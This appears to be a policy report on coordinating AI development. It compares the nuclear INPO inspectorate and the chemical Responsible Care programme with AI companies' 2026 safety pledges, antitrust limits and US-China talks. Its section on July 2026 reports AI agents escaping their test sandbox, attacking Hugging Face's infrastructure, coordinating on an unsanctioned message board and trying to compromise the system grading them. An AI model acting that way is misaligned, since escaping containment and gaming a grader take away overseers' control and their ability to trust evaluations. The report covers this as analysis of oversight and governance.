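By 2010 INPO was sending a team of about 20 people to each American nuclear site every two years. A third were permanent staff, a third were on long-term loan from the industry, and the rest came from other operators for that one inspection. They spent two weeks at the plant, watching crews at work and in simulators and examining maintenance, training and management. Wilkinson had wanted inspectors to compare each plant with the best performance in the industry rather than with a legal minimum.

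INPO used the team's findings to grade each plant from 1, the best, to 5. At a yearly conference, INPO's president gathered the operators' chief executives in a private room and revealed every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it there and then. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut the plant, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

In 1980, Wilkinson expected to put inspection results on the public record, but INPO later kept them confidential. Confidentiality may make operators more open with inspectors, but it means the public has to trust an organisation that the industry pays for. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised this conflict of interest.

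A bad grade can also raise an operator's insurance premiums. In 1980 the operators were setting up a mutual insurer, now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, to cover the cost of replacement electricity after an accident. Payments would start six months after the accident, at $2 million a week for the first year and $1 million a week for the second, or about $156 million in all. The expected premium was $1.7 million a year for each reactor, far more than INPO's fees. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, explains that an operator must belong to INPO to buy a policy and that the insurer uses INPO's inspections to set premiums.

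INPO can also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant or revoke its licence. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job, and the company's response did not satisfy them. The regulator ordered the plant to shut, and a panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, more than three years after the first warnings. Inspections and embarrassment before other executives had not been enough, and INPO had needed a regulator that could stop the company from operating.

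### Rees's argument

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains that competently run companies agreed to all this because one operator's accident could ruin every operator. After Three Mile Island, a company with a perfect record faced the same frightened public and stricter rules as the plant's owner. Improving its own plants could not protect it from an accident by the worst operator in the country. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* gives the same reason for an unusual arrangement in which the companies collectively oversee INPO while INPO puts pressure on each of them.

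Operators already had a shared downside, one of Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's conditions for cooperation, before 1979. From 1975, federal law required them to share any costs of a major accident that exceeded the responsible company's ordinary insurance. They did not set up an inspectorate then. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* points out that they would have paid only after an accident, whereas premiums to their own insurer were due every year. The accident itself probably mattered more. The nine months it took to set up INPO show how quickly companies can act after a disaster, but these companies had known about the risk for years without acting.

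Companies that share a reputation may also protect it by hiding problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both of them began to come out. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did. The companies kept the public from learning more about the accident out of the same fear that led them to pay for inspections.

### INPO's effect on safety

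American nuclear plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns in 2010 than thirty years earlier, and their rate of radiation accidents was about a sixth of its 1980s level. Rees considered INPO highly successful.

It is hard to know how much of this improvement was due to INPO. All the operators joined, so there are no non-member plants to compare with. The regulator was also changing its rules. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* describes the task force the regulator set up to revise basic safety policy, and The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits the accident with more regulation and stronger enforcement. Operators were gaining experience as well, and they earned more when their reactors ran without interruption.

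Peach Bottom is the best evidence that INPO added something to the regulator's work, because INPO's inspectors raised concerns before the regulator closed the plant. But INPO also missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, after years of inspections by both INPO and the regulator, workers there found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. INPO probably made American plants safer, but nobody can say by how much.

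### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried something similar with much weaker enforcement. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, adopted it in October 1989, nearly five years after Bhopal. Trellis' *Responsible Care Progress Report 2000* dates the American launch to 1988. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990.

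Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, with its ten principles and more than 100 management practices. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. One of the association's directors called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the reports on toxic emissions that American manufacturers must file with the government. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members, which isn't possible for INPO.

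Because a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, they weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity:

weighted emissions = sum of (pounds of each chemical released ÷ its reporting threshold in pounds).

The threshold is the smallest accidental spill that requires emergency action. It is one pound for a highly toxic substance such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. King and Lenox then estimated what each plant would normally emit from its number of employees and line of business, and scored it on the difference between its actual emissions and that estimate.

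Companies in the programme tended to be bigger and better known than those outside it, and to pollute more than was typical for their line of business. They did not improve faster than the others. In the main analysis they improved more slowly, but this result disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme did not help than that it did harm. Emissions across the industry fell by almost half during the period, so the industry's association could have claimed credit for real progress.

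Members may have reported their emissions more accurately than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier in King and Lenox's study. King and Lenox also did not measure worker safety or accidents, which Responsible Care covered too.

King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions. A dirty company could join, look as responsible as its cleaner competitors and change very little. They suggest an industry code needs "informed outsiders" who can inspect companies and penalise them, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could. They also mention that INPO had fewer members and that regulation limited competition among them, so sanctions may not explain the whole difference. The chemical industry did not introduce outside certification until the 2000s.

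### How far the case applies to AI companies

An American utility in 1979 usually had a local monopoly, and a state commission set its prices. It could not take customers from a neighboring utility by spending less on safety. If it spent more, it could ask the commission to let it recover the cost from its customers, and President Carter urged the commissions to agree quickly. The utilities therefore gained little from cheating in the game described earlier. An AI company that delays a model for an inspection, however, could lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

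Competition also makes INPO's methods harder to copy. Utilities could lend engineers to inspect each other's reactors because they had little to lose if other utilities learned from them. AI companies would have to show their most valuable secrets to competitors' staff, so independent auditors or embedded evaluators would suit them better. The Oil & Gas Journal raised the same problem when a presidential commission suggested a body like INPO for offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. It added that joint action by oil executives raises antitrust concerns that are less serious for regulated utilities.

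*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* argues that AI companies also share a reputation, so one developer's carelessness could set back the whole industry. It describes the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by AI companies, as the beginnings of an INPO, but says it has a very long way to go. The paper proposes making insurance compulsory, preferably through a mutual insurer owned by the companies. The insurer could inspect them with government approval and some protection from antitrust law, and it would have no stake in which of them won the race.

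If insurance were compulsory, companies could not avoid inspection by opting out. But according to the same paper, commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion, and an AI catastrophe could cost far more. Premiums alone would give companies too little reason to prevent the worst accidents, so a regulator would also need the power to stop dangerous projects. Developers need no federal licence to train a model, so an AI inspectorate could not rely on a regulator with the kind of power used to close Peach Bottom.

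Hatz finds that researchers are fairly optimistic about basing domestic AI safety rules on those for nuclear power. One proposal would require developers to show in advance that their risks are below set limits. Inspectors could not derive those limits from INPO's method of comparing operators with the best in the industry, because even the best current practice among AI companies might be unsafe. Reactor operators were running familiar designs and could see from the best plants what was achievable.

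INPO also required less of its members than a pacing agreement would require of AI companies. It wanted them to run their existing plants better, which usually also meant running them with fewer interruptions. The nine months are therefore a better guide to how soon AI companies could set up common safety inspections after a serious accident than to how soon they could agree to slow down.

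## The frontier AI companies, 2023-2026

On 29 September 2026, executives from six American technology companies signed a common set of safety promises at the White House. This was 75 days after Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed an attack that turned out to have been carried out by OpenAI's AI agents. America's nuclear operators took nine months after the Three Mile Island accident to found INPO, their safety organization. The AI companies promised to monitor and audit their models but did not promise to build them more slowly. OpenAI and Anthropic independently held back some training that autumn.

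### Early promises

In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would have outside experts test their models before release and share information about risks. Within a week, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to work on safety together. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, each promised to set a level above which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

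These were joint voluntary commitments, the second of the four levels. Each company set its own limits and judged its own compliance, as chemical companies did under Responsible Care.

In November 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published the results of their first joint pre-release test of a model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the testers got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked. The test measured the model's abilities and safeguards, not whether Anthropic had kept a promise to its rivals.

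OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models already released to the public. The International Center for Law & Economics cites the episode as a sign that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, discourages companies from sharing unreleased models. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep such models from a rival, so the law may explain only part of their caution.

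Anthropic had made a stronger promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. That could have meant holding back its models while its rivals continued developing theirs. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

By June, Anthropic was asking for shared restraint. According to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*, the company said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asked for a law that would let the government block the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

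### The July attack and the employees' letter

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI can exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents escaped the closed environment meant to contain them. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board and tried to compromise the system grading them. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI research model. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI's later technical report says the company traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

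OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and slowed other development. Fortune (2026) reported that several outside experts thought the attack might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed this by the end of July.

That month 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the technical and governance tools to pace the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask their employers to slow down.

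The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. A public list of names can weaken each company's expectation that the others will race. But the companies gave up nothing by signing, and a rival could not infer from the signatures that any training run would stop.

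### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was speeding up its own development (recursive self-improvement). Amodei also worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

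He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access close to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Only the first step of Amodei's plan was a commitment. Hughes had named the ships to scrap in 1921, but Amodei did not name a speed or ask his rivals to cancel particular training runs, which made his essay easier to endorse. Miller (2026) notes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed versions of the plan within hours.

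Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too. He also said the company did not need to wait for a law or antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied without endorsing the plan, arguing that companies already have a strong incentive to correct their models because customers will not buy a dangerous product.

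Talks had begun before the essay. In mid-September OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, which puts their start around August. Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, again without any agreement that others would do the same.

### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump on 29 September. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

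- internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour such as hacking
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board to oversee the rest

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accepted that governments might later turn its terms into law, and said in the text that they would carry them out regardless (reprinted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Executives of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence'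 accord*.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a fair summary of what the Accord does for pacing, since the companies agreed to no limit on training. It understates the third layer, because auditors who found a company's controls failing would give outsiders information they now lack. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories named no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass their audits without anyone being able to compare the results.

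The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and set deadlines. The broadcaster CNA (2026) reported that by 31 December each company would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it would put its controls in place. The companies also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and would "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then.

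Companies must hire auditors within 93 days of the signing, and the January deadline is 124 days after the signing. A company can meet the hiring deadline before an auditor has checked anything. Until the audits begin, the Accord is a second-level commitment with a promise to reach the third level.

### What the embedded evaluators can see

Anthropic kept at least part of its September pledge within five weeks. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models remained off limits, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

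Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR was the only evaluator with this level of access. The biosecurity group SecureBio, for example, was reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needed Anthropic's approval to publish.

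OpenAI moved more slowly and offered less. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo would examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, METR would focus on alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce would look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire would analyse models during training runs.

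| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about whether models subvert safeguards |
| Staff | Employees can share information as they would with a colleague | Only pre-approved staff can talk freely |
| Publication | No company veto | Two reports |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

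Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded assessment and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

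In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but said the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. He is right that it falls short of employee-level access. Altman had promised the same kind of access as Anthropic, but OpenAI delivered a set of separate investigations.

The evaluators also depend on the companies they examine. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and both sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish. METR takes no payment for risk assessments but accepts access and computing credits from developers. The evaluation teams are also small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. By comparison, INPO sends about 20 people to inspect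 a single nuclear site.

METR still produced a useful finding quickly, reporting in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Rivals and legislators would need facts like this to set a limit on speed, but a rival would also need to know promptly if a secret run had begun. METR works inside both companies, but the team at Anthropic may not share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This protects trade secrets but makes it harder for METR to compare the two companies' progress.

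### The two statements of 30 November

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic had also acted without waiting for Congress. It had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had paused the general release of new frontier models.

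Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if security and safety work had not progressed enough by January. The company moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period for newly trained models that advance the frontier. During that time, its researchers can use the new model for safety work but not to improve the abilities of future models. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a company trained such a model every 120 days and could not start on the next until the wait ended, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by about 12%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 50% to 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working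 with the older model.

On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI could surpass people. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient, starting with people's ability to monitor its models. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier.

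OpenAI wants to define the thresholds with perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has N pieces and the model gave the piece that actually came next a probability of p each time, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gave four successive pieces probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 would have a perplexity of 64^(1/4), or about 2.8. A better model that gave each piece a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

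A single number might limit AI as tonnage limited battleships in 1921, but outsiders would find AI harder to measure. Pachocki himself acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Altman and Brockman did not name the first limit, the body that would check it or the penalty for exceeding it. They left companies to agree on the standards, whereas Amodei wants public agencies or licensed third parties to be able to block training and deployment.

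### Who has slowed down

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company slowing down, having delayed a training run and paused general releases. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but by late November it had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, as Mowshowitz noted on his blog, thezvi.

Google shows little sign of slowing. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Releases are an imperfect guide to the pace of training, since a company may finish training a model months before selling it. But Hassabis's endorsement of pacing did not stop Google from competing at full strength in the market. The public record is too thin to determine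 whether Meta and xAI have slowed their training.

| Step | Date | Days after the trigger | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face discloses the attack | 16 July 2026 | 0 | Trigger |
| Employees' letter | By 29 July | At most 13 | Request to government |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google discuss safety | Around August | About 30 | Talks |
| Amodei's essay | 12 September | 58 | Unilateral pledge |
| OpenAI pauses training | September | 47 to 76 | Unilateral |
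| White House Accord | 29 September | 75 | Joint, voluntary |
| Anthropic announces METR's access | 15 October | 91 | Unilateral, with outside checks |
| OpenAI signs with four assessors | 16 November | 123 | Unilateral, with outside checks |
| Anthropic announces its delay and 14-day wait | 30 November | 137 | Unilateral |
| OpenAI proposes capability limits | 30 November | 137 | Proposal |
| Deadline for external auditors | 31 December | 168 | Joint, with checks promised |
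| Deadline for standards and board review | 31 January 2027 | 199 | Joint, with checks promised |

None of these steps is binding. If the count starts at Amodei's essay instead of the attack, signing took 17 days and embedding the first evaluators took 33. If it starts at the White House commitments of July 2023, the same steps took about 38 and 39 months. The short figures measure how fast the companies reacted to a scare, using ideas and relationships they already had. They don't measure how long the companies would need to agree on a common slowdown, because they have not signed one.

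### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some, such as price fixing, as illegal without weighing their benefits. They judge most others by the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. A March 2026 analysis in Lawfare described a coordinated pause as a hard case.

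A later essay in Lawfare explained why designing a pause well increases the antitrust risk. A credible pause has to specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides, and each company has to verify that the others have stopped. A court could see this as a detailed agreement among competitors about when to bring products to market.

A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap, unsafe work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because defendants cannot argue under the rule of reason that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing is dangerous would be making much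 the same argument.

Some lawyers think antitrust law may allow the companies to cooperate. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output in the long run and could qualify as a restriction needed for a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says the companies hurt themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have agreed on safety protocols and treated any delay in releases as a consequence.

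Even a safety standard can create antitrust problems if companies agree not to exceed it. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on emissions technology and agreed not to do better than the law required.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers limited antitrust protection. If companies notify the government of a joint research venture, courts judge it under the rule of reason, and companies that lose usually owe only actual damages rather than triple damages. But the Act's definition of a venture generally excludes agreements that restrict a member's other research, as a pacing agreement would. The Mercatus Center has asked regulators to presume that genuine joint research on AI helps competition, but its proposal covers research, testing and validation and would not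 clearly protect an agreement to slow down.

Companies also lack current government guidance on collaborating with competitors. The Biden administration withdrew the existing guidelines in December 2024. The Trump administration asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by the summer, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

In September, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, had already said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption. Some state officials also oppose exceptions for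 particular industries, according to the law firm Wiley's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*.

Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. He offered to meet any company with a concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. He pointed to a 2014 statement that allows companies to share information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that this statement does not settle whether companies can coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

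Antitrust law is therefore a good reason for companies not to sign a private slowdown agreement, but it is a poor excuse for doing nothing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google talked about safety without an antitrust waiver, and the law did not stop Anthropic from delaying its own model. Congress could avoid most of the antitrust problem by imposing a common limit itself, as Amodei now proposes.

### Incumbents and newcomers

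Some critics think an agreement would protect the companies that wrote it. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the request for an exemption a pretext for a cartel. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks Amodei's proposed law would protect frontier companies because they can afford "armies of lawyers" and smaller ones cannot. He also thinks Amodei says too little about who would restrain the officials in charge.

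The accusation has some merit. A freeze favours whoever is ahead, as it did in 1921, and OpenAI has proposed to measure progress with a number it calculates itself. But the steps so far do not fit the accusation very well. Anthropic's delay hurts Anthropic and gives its competitors time to catch up. Rules that apply only above a high level of capability would not affect most small companies, although they would burden a newcomer just as it became a serious rival. An agreement that companies negotiated in private would deserve more suspicion than a public law with the same limits.

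### Investors and the companies close behind

Delaying a release is expensive because a frontier model does not stay at the frontier for long. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that developers recover much of their training costs in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins fall. If that period lasts four months and competitors keep to their schedules, a six-week delay removes about a third of it.

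Anthropic and OpenAI filed confidentially for stock market listings in the summer of 2026, at valuations of $1 trillion or more. OpenAI put off its listing while it worked on safety. Anthropic listed in November at $83 a share, and the price briefly fell below that the following week. Holland & Knight counts directors' duties to shareholders among the legal risks of a pacing agreement.

Investors have not clearly punished restraint, though. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 on the morning Amodei announced the delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, because prices move for many reasons and investors may have expected worse news.

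Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If the nearest competitor is three months behind, six weeks is half the lead. Amodei also estimated that American models are no more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models in most cases.

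A simple calculation shows how much time an agreement among the leaders could buy. Suppose they are m months ahead and slow to a fraction g of full speed, while a follower keeps going at full speed. The follower catches up after

m/(1 − g) months.

When the follower catches up, the leaders have given up as many months of progress as they were ahead, however much they slowed down. If they have a six-month lead and go at half speed, the follower catches up after a year, and the leaders have gained six months for safety work. To gain more time, they would have to let the follower pass them or slow it down too. Even a 12-month lead would provide only the minimum of the one to two years that Amodei wants, and only if every American company joined the slowdown.

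Followers may depend on the leaders' published research and on copying their models, in which case they would slow down if the leaders did. The calculation also assumes that losing the lead would be unacceptable, which not everyone believes.

Those who fear losing to China draw the opposite conclusion from the same gap, and the White House has largely sided with them. Amodei shares part of their concern. He opposes a full pause because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first, and he wants to keep export controls on chips. But he thinks slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. That is plausible for a wait of a few weeks, but for a slowdown of a year or more it would be true only if the lead were larger than he describes or China kept to the same limits.

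### Critics who want more

In June the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused Anthropic of talking about a pause it did not plan to take, calling this "the most incredible, cost-free piece of rhetoric" (Outlook Business, *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*). The training delay is some evidence against him, since it had a cost. But Anthropic intends to start the run in January and still rejects a full pause.

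Mowshowitz makes the more detailed criticism in thezvi. He supports risk reports and outside tests but thinks a company could satisfy the requirements without becoming safer. He says Anthropic already keeps one safety framework to comply with SB 53, a California law, and another that it follows in practice. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Mowshowitz also doubts that audits will matter unless somebody can act on the results.

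The Peach Bottom case supports him, because INPO needed a regulator to shut down the plant. METR can embarrass Anthropic by publishing its findings, and under the Accord an auditor can report to a company's board, but neither can stop a training run.

*How to pace the US frontier*, published by AI Futures Project in August, suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation, although the group's Plan A scenario has international coordination come first. A national law would bind Google, Meta and xAI as well as the two companies that have announced pauses, and none of them would have to trust the others to sign an agreement.

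## The United States and China on AI, 2023-2026

An American law that slowed OpenAI and Google would leave Chinese developers free to catch up. The United States and China first signed a common warning about advanced AI in November 2023. By early December 2026, they had also agreed to keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control, to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. They had not agreed to limit the AI that either country trains or to let anyone check what it trains.

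### From Bletchley to Lima

In June 2023 Britain announced a summit on AI safety and later invited China. At Bletchley Park on 1 November, 28 countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration. It warned that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised joint research and more summits, but it set no limits. Two weeks later President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in California and agreed that their governments would talk about AI.

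American officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 with a Chinese team led by the foreign ministry, for one day of talks on AI that had taken six months to arrange. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their industry. The two sides issued no joint statement, and they held no second round during the Biden administration.

The two governments made more progress on the narrower question of human control over nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use them. The United States, Britain and France had already promised this in 2022. The promise required little of either the United States or China, because neither wanted to hand that decision to a machine. Outsiders can't verify that either country is keeping the promise without seeing how its nuclear command works.

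President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. At a summit in Paris that February, China signed a declaration on AI that the United States refused to sign.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The next formal dialogue on AI took place in New York on 20 September 2026, 28 months after the Geneva talks. According to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side in trade talks with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer that also covered AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism. The Geneva talks had not continued after the administration that arranged them left office, so the two governments had to start again.

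Discussing AI in the trade talks brings in officials who influence chip sales, the issue China cares about most. It also means that disputes over tariffs and farm goods can disrupt the AI dialogue.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 25 and 26 September the governments published separate but nearly identical texts. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two governments differ more over what Trump and Xi agreed when they met again, in Shenzhen on 19 November.

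| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen meeting | Humans must take part in any military decision that AI makes | Both countries should prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control |

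"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use it, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, but the Chinese text kept "AI". The difference does no harm while the two sides are only talking. In an agreement to limit superintelligence, they would have to decide whether the word meant all AI or only systems far more capable than people.

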